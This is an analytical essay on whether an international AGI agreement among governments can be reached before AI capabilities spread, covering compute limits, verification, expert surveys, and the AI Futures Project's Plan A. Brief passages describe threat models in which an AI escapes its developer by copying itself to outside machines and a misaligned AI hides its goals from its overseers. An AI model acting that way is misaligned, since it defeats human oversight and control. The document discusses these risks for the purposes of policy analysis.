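# Can a Slow International Consensus on AGI Be Reached Before the Capability Spreads?

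## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches humans at essentially all cognitive work. Several companies are openly trying to build it, and governments have begun to discuss what international rules should apply. Proposals range from shared safety tests to a ban on the most advanced systems. All of them take time to negotiate, and in that time the technology gets cheaper to build and easier to obtain.

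The question is whether governments can reach an agreement that works before the capability spreads so far that no agreement could control it. If the agreement takes longer than that, governments will end up signing rules for something already stored on hard drives in dozens of countries.

"An agreement that works" needs both signatures and verification, which is a way for states that distrust each other to check that the others are keeping their word. Somebody has to build and staff the verification system, so the first period ends when the inspectors can do their job.

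The second period is complicated too, because each capability spreads on its own schedule. A system at the frontier (the most capable AI in existence at a given time) may be free to download two years later, when more capable systems exist, so an agreement can come too late for one capability and still be in time for the next.

The time needed to reach a consensus and the time before the capability spreads are not independent. Limits on chips or research could slow the spread. Delay also tends to make a consensus harder to reach, because as more states and firms become able to build a system, more of them have to be party to the deal.

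### How an AI model is built and run

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In training, computers find these weights by running the model on enormous amounts of text, images and other data and repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the outputs score better. Inference is the use of the finished model.

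Both take compute, or computing power. The word can mean the chips themselves or the amount of calculation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, Aguirre (2025) estimates that training the leading models of that time took 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, that many would take around a billion years.

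According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, the main stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running one copy of the finished system can take as little as a server or two. A treaty restricting training would therefore have to cover a fairly small number of very large buildings, whereas one restricting use would have to cover everyone with a server.

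That contrast is now a little weaker, because many recent models do better when they work through a problem in long intermediate steps, which uses more compute at inference. So someone with the weights but few chips gets a slower or weaker system than a company with a data centre.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. It rises as researchers find better methods and better data, so a model with last year's abilities costs less to train this year, even on the same chips. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that this progress may weaken any system of control that works by limiting compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes a scenario in which software improves very fast and others can easily copy the improvements. In that scenario, shortly after the best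 models can help a novice develop a biological weapon, novices will have enough compute to train such models themselves.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. With a closed model, users send requests to the company's computers without receiving the weights. Bengio and colleagues explain that a developer cannot recall weights after release, and that people who have them can remove the safeguards.

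### AGI, superintelligence and where things stand

Definitions of AGI vary. Bengio and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks, which is close to the sense used here. OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which arguably includes physical labour. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Someone using the CNAS definition could say that AGI already exists, while someone using OpenAI's would still be waiting for robots that can do physical work.

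Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, sort definitions of AGI by the work at which AI must match humans: AI research, science in general, all cognitive work, or all work including physical work. They think AI could plausibly reach these milestones in that order. If so, the first would be a problem for treaty-makers, because AI that does AI research would speed up gains in algorithmic efficiency, and with them the spread of other AI capabilities, possibly well before anyone agrees that AGI exists.

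Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Some proposals for an agreement cover AGI and others cover only superintelligence, and a deadline for one may not apply to the other.

AGI is no longer a remote prospect. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. As of December 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a mostly Chinese group of experts, describes AI systems moving from supplying information to carrying out tasks. It reports that some systems match or exceed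 the human baseline on particular kinds of test.

Negele and colleagues think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, with a real chance that it comes earlier. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, expects in its scenario *Plan A* (2026) that companies will build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years. These forecasts could easily be wrong, but a treaty process that takes decades, as some past ones did, would run past the end of both forecast periods.

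### Research, policy and institutions

People who call for "consensus" on AI can mean different kinds of agreement. Research consensus is broad agreement among experts on what the risks are and what would reduce them. Policy consensus is broad agreement among governments on what to allow, limit or forbid. There are also the institutions that inspect, collect reports and respond when somebody breaks the rules.

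Governments can agree on the evidence without agreeing on what to do. More than 100 experts, some nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the report by Bengio and colleagues, but it makes no policy recommendations. The report also gives a reason why governments might wait, which is that rules made too early may entrench measures that do not work. But waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed. The report calls this the "evidence dilemma".

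How hard it is to reach a research consensus depends on what researchers must agree on. In a statement released in late 2025, tens of thousands of people asked for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and once the public strongly supports it. It is much harder for experts to agree that somebody has solved a danger than that the danger is serious, and it could take far longer. A government might reasonably impose a limit once experts agree that the danger is serious, but wait to lift it until they agree that the danger has been solved.

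The World Internet Conference report assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most did relatively well on having organisations in place and worse on safety evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. An international body would depend on these national arrangements for much of its information.

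How long this takes depends partly on whether the steps have to happen in sequence. The delays add up if governments wait for the researchers and the institution-builders wait for the governments, whereas work done in parallel takes only as long as its slowest part.

### Four meanings of "widely available"

The other period ends when a capability is too widely available to control. "Widely available" is at least as ambiguous as "consensus" and can mean any of the following.

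1. **Hosted access.** Anyone can pay to use the system, or use it free, but it runs on its owner's computers and the owner can withdraw it.
2. **Open download.** Anyone can copy the weights and run the model on their own or rented machines.
3. **Rival training.** Many firms or states have the chips, money and skill to train a comparable model from scratch.
4. **Small-scale training.** One person or group can train a comparable model on a small computer.

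More than a billion people already use AI through hosted access. That alone does not put the systems out of control, because a government that can give orders to the company hosting a system can still have it changed or switched off. However, developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Bengio and colleagues note that this technique, called distillation, can spread advanced capabilities even when the stronger model is closed. Thieves could also steal a closed model's weights, turning it into something like an open download.

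An invented case shows how far apart the deadlines can be. In January 2027 an American company finishes a model, trained with 10^26 FLOP, that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. That month the company starts selling hosted access, with filters that block requests for such help. The authorities can end this access whenever they choose.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate how long rivals would take to train a comparable model. If the United States paused alone, they think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, they think the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years. In the example, the Chinese company would catch up in the middle of 2027 and the next closest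 actor in early 2029. Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, so if that gap holds, a comparable open-weight model would be available to download by about the end of 2027.

Small-scale training can be measured against the MIRI draft, which would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which makes them a small computer by the standards of the field. One H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP a second at full speed. At half speed, sixteen would perform about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year and need 400 years to train the model in the example.

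For the job to fit into a single year, then, algorithmic efficiency has to improve 400-fold. If it improves by a factor r every year, that takes log 400 / log r years:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a 400-fold gain | A one-year training run could begin in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8.6 | 2035 |
| 3 times | 5.5 | 2032 |
| 10 times | 2.6 | 2029 |

The rates are illustrative. The calculation ignores cheaper and faster chips, which would bring the dates forward. It also assumes that better methods help small machines as much as large ones, which may overstate the gains for small machines.

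Suppose a treaty comes into force in January 2030, about two years too late to stop people from downloading the 2027 model. If efficiency triples every year, nobody can yet train such a model on sixteen chips, and inspectors who track large groups of chips can still catch anyone training its more dangerous successor. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, machines too small for inspectors to track have been able to train the 2027 model since the summer of 2029. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about the AI Futures Project's scenario, treats this as the point where deals between distrustful powers become impossible, since anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

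Which deadline matters depends on what the agreement is meant to do. A licensing scheme for companies that sell access to a model fails once people can download an equivalent. A cap on large training runs can still limit future models after that, until small machines are enough to train them.

Not every deadline is certain to arrive. RAND, the American policy research organisation, describes a dispute over whether rivals will always catch up with the first country to have AGI. One view is that they eventually will, through investment and imitation, and that only the speed is in doubt. The other is that the first country might entrench its lead permanently. Rival training might then never become common, and the concern would be the leader itself.

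A fifth sense of "spread" also causes confusion. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor use "diffusion" to mean businesses and institutions learning to use AI productively, a process that took decades for electricity and computing. They agree that the knowledge needed to build models moves between countries quickly. A technology that changes an economy slowly can still very quickly reach somebody who wants to misuse it.

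### The four positions

The first position is that an agreement will last only if it rests on research consensus, policy consensus and new institutions, and that building these will take decades. The second is that a deal between the United States and China would be much faster and would be enough, or would at least buy time. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the two countries reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The third, held by Scher and colleagues, is that a coalition led by the same two countries should halt the advance towards superintelligence first and leave the scientific questions to be settled during the halt, however long that takes. The fourth, which Narayanan and Kapoor represent, is that no capability threshold brings sudden, uncontrollable effects, so agreement does not have to come before the capability spreads.

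## The case that a durable consensus takes decades

The slow view rests on three claims. Governments do not accept burdensome limits until experts agree on the danger. Once experts agree, governments still have to settle who bears the burden. After that, someone has to hire inspectors, find the money and pass the laws, and then find out whether the system catches cheating. Each step can take years and, on this view, has to wait for the one before.

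### How far the experts agree

A government that limits AI gives up income and perhaps military strength now to avoid a harm that has not happened yet. Opponents at home will ask how anyone knows the harm is real, and a government whose experts contradict one another has no good answer. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from Chatham House, the London international affairs institute, argues that states cannot reach agreements without a shared basic assessment of risk. It adds that nobody can enforce a rule while the parties dispute what counts as compliance.

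Arms control offers an encouraging but slow precedent. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021), a paper on cooperation among AI policy researchers, describes how technical and social scientists jointly opposed anti-ballistic-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. They agreed on concrete policy goals, stayed in touch with Soviet colleagues and eventually persuaded key officials, which helped make the 1972 treaty possible. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled publicly in the early 2000s and arguably lost their chance to shape policy.

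AI researchers are somewhere between these two cases. In autumn 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. It put most questions to random subsets of respondents to keep the survey short, and worded many questions in more than one way to see how much the wording mattered.

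The median respondent saw a 5 per cent chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The mean estimate was 9 per cent. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 10 per cent or more. But 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

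Seventy per cent of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority, but they were divided on slowing down. Asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35 per cent chose a slower rate, 38 per cent a faster one and 27 per cent the current one. A government could not have cited these answers as a mandate to restrict development.

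Scher and colleagues cite the same survey as evidence that a broad consensus already exists. They are right that most researchers take the threat seriously. But a researcher can believe there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction and still want faster progress, perhaps to cure diseases sooner, so a consensus that the danger deserves attention does little to bring about a treaty.

The numbers are also shaky. Grace and colleagues asked one group for the chance that advances in AI cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and another group for the chance that this happens because humans cannot control AI. Loss of control is only one possible cause, so it cannot be more likely than all causes combined, yet the median answer was 10 per cent for loss of control and 5 per cent for any cause.

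Forecasts of AI capability have also held up poorly. In 2023, experts' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. AI solved famous open problems in about three years. If expert opinion lags that far behind the technology, a government that waits for experts to agree may wait until after the danger has arrived.

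Only 15 per cent of the people contacted took part in the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them had an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many others declined for the same reason, the survey overstates how worried the field was.

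Newer surveys suggest that AI researchers are more worried. In one reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The figure in 2023 was 35 per cent, although some of the gap may come from differences in the questions.

Greater worry does not necessarily bring greater agreement. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025, in which participants answered anonymously over several rounds, saw one another's ratings and reasons, and could revise their own. This process removes disagreements that come only from misunderstanding. The experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 kinds of risk they rated, assuming companies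 and governments took no new measures. Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a lower bar than in the 2023 survey. Assuming cost-effective precautions, the experts put the chance at 10 per cent or less for all but five of the risks.

Yet when Saeri and colleagues asked experts for their three greatest concerns, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27 per cent of the lists. Power centralisation appeared on 24 per cent and disinformation on 22 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report* gives its contributors' shared account of the evidence, but Bengio and colleagues note that experts also disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and economists about what it will do to jobs and wages.

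Different dangers call for different treaties. People worried about terrorists want to restrict who can use a model, while people worried about loss of control want to restrict what companies train. Those worried about concentrated power may want to spread the models more widely, which would make the first two problems worse.

### Who bears the cost

Even if the experts agreed, countries could still race to build advanced AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a working paper on coordination failures, draws on a standard result from game theory in which everyone understands the danger and races anyway. In a simple version, each of N countries chooses between racing and holding back. A country that races gains g but causes harm h, which is shared equally among all N countries, so the racer bears only h/N. Each country is therefore better off racing whenever g is greater than h/N.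 But if every country races, each ends up with g − h, so when h is greater than g, they would all have done better to hold back.

If racing gains a country g = 10 and causes h = 30 in harm, split equally among all the countries, then with two countries a racer bears 15 of the harm it causes and does better to hold back. With five countries it bears only 6, so it does better to race, but if all five race, each has a net loss of 20. Each country's incentive to race therefore grows as more countries become able to race.

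The calculation changes if the harm is not divided among countries. A catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy the racing country completely, however many others it also destroyed. A government convinced of this might gladly hold back as long as it expected the others to do the same, and Dasdan notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed some arms races in this way. Its difficulty would then be trusting the others, which inspectors can help with, rather than resisting the temptation to race. So expert agreement could do more than the pessimists allow, but only if experts agreed that the danger is likely and would also fall on whoever causes it.

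The burdens and benefits now fall very unevenly, including between countries. Experts in Saeri and colleagues' study held developers and governments most responsible for addressing the risks, and rated users and the public most vulnerable. Chatham House sees little reason for the United States to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights. Many developing countries care more about getting chips and models than about limiting them, and a cap would require them to give up something they have not yet had.

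Rivals also tend to suspect that a proposed limit serves whoever proposes it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed to lock in American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both stood to gain from limits. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a broad AI agreement is likely before the major powers share some understanding of what stability would mean.

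An opinion piece in the Inquirer goes further, arguing that countries now compete over how to define the risks of AI. If so, the dispute over costs also affects the research. If a country's scientists call large training runs the main danger, foreign governments will check how many large data centres that country has, to judge whether the claim serves its interests.

### Inspectors, budgets and legal powers

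An agreed limit still needs inspectors who can enforce it. They need the legal right to enter data centres, enough skill to tell a training run from ordinary use, and a way to work without taking trade secrets. They also need practice, because a government will want to see them find deliberately hidden training runs in trials before it relies on them for its security.

Hardly any of this exists at the necessary scale. Chatham House reports that the European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, which took years to negotiate. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, less than the major AI companies spend in a week. Industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion. Inspectors do not need to match that sum, since they only have to check the machines, not build them. But regulators mostly cannot match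 the companies' salaries, and they often depend on what the developers choose to tell them.

Money alone would not remove the delay, because it cannot create trust between governments. Hatz describes work by Jeffrey Ding on American cooperation over nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The more complex the safety technology, the more trust the two sides needed before they could share it, because each risked exposing sensitive information. AI inspections would probably run into the same problem.

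### Why not hurry, and why include so many states?

Negotiators who run out of time tend to settle for a text that everyone can sign. Chatham House warns that the United Nations, which works by consensus, may agree only on the weakest AI terms that all its members will accept. A pledge that developers will act responsibly, for example, prohibits no specific conduct. More specific promises may still not be binding. Robinson points out in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI* that the commitments from the Seoul AI summit remained voluntary.

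A hasty treaty that sets real limits has other problems. Most governments need their legislature to ratify what they sign, and legislators answer to voters and companies whom nobody has yet persuaded. If the legislature does ratify the treaty, the next government inherits an expensive restriction without having accepted the reasons for it, and may drop it at the first provocation.

This fear is reasonable, but no amount of preparation makes a treaty permanent. The United States has left the World Health Organization and international climate accords, which had decades of science and nearly every country behind them. It also left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, thirty years after signing it. A slow consensus probably still makes an agreement last longer, and thirty years of restraint in AI would be extremely useful.

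Those who think a durable consensus takes decades also want most states inside the agreement, partly for legitimacy. Two people who worked with the UN's advisory body on AI argue, in a commentary published by the National University of Singapore, that AI is too important for a handful of companies or a few powerful states to control. The Elders, a group of former political leaders, call for a more inclusive global dialogue and note that the harms often fall on the most vulnerable people. Countries that had no say in a rule also have less reason to help enforce it. Hatz notes that control by a club of technologically advanced states risks dividing the world into haves and have-nots, an old complaint about the nuclear regime.

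The other reason for wide membership is that it leaves companies fewer places to evade the limits. If forty countries limit training runs, a company can put its data centre in a country that doesn't.

Wide membership makes strong rules harder and slower to agree on, because each party brings its own interests and, under a consensus procedure, can block the text. On this view, the best result would be a treaty that includes nearly every state and sets firm limits on training, but it would also take the longest to reach.

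### Broad institutions, but not in decades

Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Robinson, a former president of Ireland and UN human rights commissioner, is among the best-known advocates of broad institutions. Üzümcü knows what such a body involves because he used to head the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors verify a nearly universal ban. Robinson and her fellow Elders have been calling for an international AI safety body since May 2023. They also reject industry self-regulation and think the permissive approach that governments took to the internet would be unfit for AI.

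The Millennium Project, an international think tank that studies the future, also looks to the United Nations. Di Berardo (2026), in *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society*, summarises an interview with the project's director, Jerome Glenn, who describes progress towards a UN-brokered agreement and quiet moves towards one between the United States and China. Glenn wants countries to build their capacity to monitor and regulate AI. He already sees signs of emerging superintelligence, and thinks the window for acting in advance is small and may be closing rapidly.

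Robinson, Üzümcü and Glenn do not propose to take decades. In September 2025, Üzümcü signed a call for international "red lines" on AI. Its more than 200 signatories wanted these in place by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. They wrote that waiting longer could leave "less room, both technically and politically" to intervene, as quoted by CoinGeek. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, complained that delay benefits only the technology companies and their backers, according to New Vision's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026).

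So these people predict that building institutions will take decades, but they don't want it to take that long. It is quite possible that the world needs broad institutions and does not have time to build them in the usual way.

A crisis might speed up agreement. Chatham House thinks a durable system may emerge only in response to one, when doing nothing has plainly become worse than cooperating. Nuclear history gives this some support. According to the works Hatz reviewed, governments between 1944 and 1951 seriously discussed plans that would normally have seemed naive. But the boldest of those plans, for international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities, failed. A crisis can get politicians to negotiate, but it doesn't supply trained inspectors, and an AI disaster bad enough to change their minds might be irreversible.

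### Agreeing on the practice without agreeing on the reasons

A better objection to the claim that consensus takes decades is that the steps need not come in order. Stix and Maas borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. The parties to such an agreement settle what to do and set aside their disagreement about why. This suits cases where the disagreement looks intractable for now and the practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters could list rights without first settling where rights come from.

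Stix and Maas were writing about AI policy researchers, some of whom worry about present harms such as biased algorithms and others about advanced AI in the long term. The two groups could jointly support rules on military AI or disinformation for different reasons. Governments could also agree on a rule without sharing the same reasons. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, thinks all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence. An authoritarian state might sign to protect its own rule, and a democracy to protect its citizens from a machine that nobody controls.

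This may help less when the practice requires a large sacrifice. The Universal Declaration was not legally binding and required little of its supporters on the day they adopted it. Under a cap on training runs, a leading AI country could lose a great deal of income and some of its lead. How much a government will give up depends on how likely it thinks the danger is. Other things being equal, a government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent should accept a loss up to a hundred times as large to remove the danger as one that puts it at 0.1 per cent. If an agreement needs both governments, it can impose no greater loss than the sceptical one will accept, unless the worried one makes up the difference.

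Governments that sign a treaty for different reasons may also disagree about it when circumstances change. Suppose three governments cap training runs at 10^26 FLOP. One fears losing control of AI systems, one fears that terrorists will use them to make pathogens, and one fears that the leading country will pull too far ahead. All three keep to the cap for some years. Then algorithmic efficiency improves until a model trained under the cap is as dangerous as those the cap was meant to prevent. The first government wants to lower the cap, and the second would rather stop people from downloading finished models. The third has nearly caught up with the leader and wants to leave the cap where it is. The treaty gives them no shared purpose they could use to settle the disagreement.

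Stix and Maas warn that such agreements can be brittle, because nobody knows in advance where the practical agreement will break down. They see these agreements as stopgaps, and add that a premature one may cut off a debate that would have led to a better policy. They think the worst result is an agreement on vague principles that hides the parties' differences and produces no concrete policy.

The approach works best for specific measures that take little money or effort, such as reporting accidents, running joint safety tests or keeping a register of large stocks of chips. A government can want any of these for its own reasons and lose little if other governments have different ones. Some of these measures are also parts of the inspection system that would otherwise be built last. Inspectors could train and make their early mistakes in data centres whose owners volunteer, years before anyone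 agrees on a limit for them to enforce.

That could shorten the slow plan by years, but it would not get a sceptical government to accept an expensive limit. Other governments would still have to persuade it, compensate it or go ahead without it.

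## The case that a deal between the United States and China is faster and enough

A government that refuses an expensive limit matters less if it has few chips. People who favour a deal between the United States and China would first get the two countries best able to build the most dangerous systems to stop racing, then bring in the rest of the world.

### Why start with two

A handful of factories make new AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China. The most advanced chips also depend on machines from a single Dutch company, as Hamamoto (2026) explains in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide to the AI Futures Project's scenario. *Introducing Plan A* claims that all the important chip companies and factories are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". That description may be too strong for the Netherlands, but Washington did persuade the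 Dutch to keep their best machines out of China.

Fewer parties should also bargain faster. Suppose each country has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a strict text, whatever the others do. The chance that both accept is 81 per cent with two countries, but the chance that all accept is less than 2 per cent with forty. The second figure is too low, because governments influence one another. Supporters of a two-country deal are counting on that influence, since other countries will have reasons to join once the two largest powers have settled the terms. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, those reasons include access to the best models and a share of the wealth they create.

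Even negotiations between two countries can be slow. In late 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Few reasonable people would disagree, yet the agreement took more than a year to negotiate, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. China tends to be sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia, its partner, had opposed similar language elsewhere. Limits on training would require both countries to give up far more than that statement did, so a deal would be quick only if both governments wanted it much more than they had wanted the statement.

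### Fear in place of a settled science

Supporters think fear could make both governments want a deal enough to make one. Both would have to fear losing control of AI, but their scientists wouldn't have to agree on how likely that is or how to prevent it. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* gives a nuclear precedent, in which adversaries cooperated because both saw that a launch caused by a misunderstanding would be devastating.

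Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, thinks AI gives governments an even better reason to cooperate than nuclear weapons do. A country's nuclear weapons are extremely unlikely to go off at home, but Kokotajlo says in an interview, Rodriguez and Cox's *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn on the people who built them. A president also can't easily use nuclear weapons to become a dictator, whereas superintelligence would be very useful for that.

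If Kokotajlo is right, winning the race may not be worth much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values winning at 100, a verified tie at 40 and losing control of its own AI at −1,000. If q is the chance that the winner loses control, the race is worth 100(1 − q) − 1,000q to a country certain to win it, which is less than 40 once q passes about 5.5 per cent. Above that point the government would prefer the tie. It needs only a rough estimate of q to decide, but it also has to know that the other country has stopped.

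China might have a further reason to agree. *Introducing Plan A* argues that China is currently losing the race, so an enforced tie would favour it.

### How Plan A would work

The most detailed proposal for such a deal is Plan A, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, but it also tries to predict what would happen if governments adopted it.

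In the scenario, AI dominates the American election of 2028. The next year the new president proposes that the two countries end the race together, and China accepts. Verification starts crudely, with lists of who owns which chips. According to Hamamoto, companies that have bought more than the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips are the first to declare them. Within a year, inspectors account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 H100s. Analysts compare chipmakers' sales records with buyers' declarations, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. By the end of 2029, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of the total. *Introducing Plan A* puts the untraced share at 1.5 per cent.

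Meanwhile, all new training stops. Companies can keep running their existing models, but each country installs devices in the other's data centres to check that nobody is training new ones. By the end of the year, most of the world has joined the agreement, called the Consortium. So Plan A relies on two countries to start the deal, which becomes multilateral within months.

Stopping research first gives engineers a little time to build better monitoring equipment. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the equipment would take one to two years to get ready, and in the scenario research resumes in 2030. If engineers started only when the governments signed and needed the full two years, the pause would have to last into 2031. The AI Futures Project therefore wants governments to fund this work before a deal. Kokotajlo expects the first equipment to cost less than $10 billion in total and to add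 between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

From 2030 the Consortium follows four principles:

- **Buy time.** Companies slow down whenever they need to in order to be confident that their systems are safe.
- **Publish the research.** Companies make almost all their training methods public, while customers' use of the models stays private. Outsiders can then spot dangerous work, or a hidden loyalty that someone has trained into a model.
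- **Spread AI widely.** Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, which leaves no single company or president with all the power.
- **Keep progress reversible.** Companies improve their models mainly by using more chips, because people can switch off a data centre but can't recall a published algorithm.

The last principle includes an odd arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could seize or destroy them. Kokotajlo worries that a deal would give both sides years to accumulate chips. If it then collapsed, they would race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute as before. Destroying the new data centres would return both sides to roughly the compute they had before the deal.

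Under the deal, each government regulates its own companies, and the two raise the limit on AI capabilities together. In 2035, when AI matches or surpasses the top human experts in every field, the governments stop raising the limit. For the next five years, vast numbers of these systems work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI's goals and behaviour to match what people want. The companies keep them in guarded data centres, and systems from different developers monitor one another. In 2040, regulators begin to allow a careful advance to superintelligence.

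In the scenario, governments agree in 2029 because they are frightened, and the chapter on alignment becoming a science is set in 2038. In the slow view, the science comes before the agreement.

The timetable might still be too slow at the start. Kokotajlo's own median estimate is that companies will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. On that estimate, there is about an even chance that the race reaches its most dangerous stage before the scenario's president proposes a deal.

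### How long the deal would have

Plan A has to finish its work before secret projects or small machines make the limits useless. These two dangers have different deadlines.

The AI Futures Project calculates in *Introducing Plan A* that a country using its hidden chips to train a military AI would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says it is still substantially uncertain about secret projects.

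The other deadline comes when small machines can train a dangerous AI. *Introducing Plan A* predicts that this will become pressing within a few decades. So Plan A does not assume that compute becomes impossible to track after ten years.

A few decades may be too generous, however. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 10^28 FLOP with the methods of 2029. Sixteen H100s running at half speed would need about 40,000 years, so algorithms would have to become 40,000 times more efficient for the chips to finish in one year. That would take just under ten years if efficiency triples every year, or 26 years if it grows by 50% a year. Better chips would shorten both periods.

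To get decades, then, the Consortium would have to slow algorithmic research a great deal. Making companies rely on larger data centres would help, but the plan also requires them to publish their methods, so any improvement the companies find is immediately available to people with hidden chips.

### A treaty that waits for a warning

Plan A asks both countries to stop training as soon as they agree. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact built on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each government would need enough confidence that the other was also constrained, but they would not need to trust each other.

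Under a conditional treaty of this kind, the two governments might agree in 2027 to halt large training runs within 30 days and admit inspectors if any AI system escapes its developer's control and copies itself to outside computers. Until that happens, companies would carry on as before.

An agreement to halt only if a warning sign appears could win over a sceptical government. If a halt would cost a country $1 trillion and its government sees a 1 per cent chance of the sign appearing, the expected cost of signing is $10 billion. The government might sign in return for that sum, or for a small concession on trade. A more worried government would get the other side's promise to halt, which it expects to need.

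The company whose system escaped will probably know first and may have reason to keep quiet. There may also be no warning. Kokotajlo points out that a capable system with the wrong goals might realise that its developers would object to them, and so hide them until it no longer had to. The governments would also have to train the inspectors and test the equipment before the warning came, because 30 days is not long enough to do either. So a conditional treaty postpones the loss of income but little of the preparation.

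### A deal made in a hurry

Some supporters expect frightened leaders to make a deal quickly after something has gone badly wrong, without a long diplomatic process beforehand. *Introducing Plan A* imagines several shocks like the one that Anthropic's Mythos model gave officials in 2026. It argues that whoever has a plausible plan ready after a crisis will shape what happens next, which is why the AI Futures Project published one now.

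Kokotajlo's favourite comparison is the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries had been close to enemies, and the Soviets kept spying on the American atomic bomb project, but their staffs constantly discussed who would do what. Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials working together in a similar way, adjusting the arrangements as they go.

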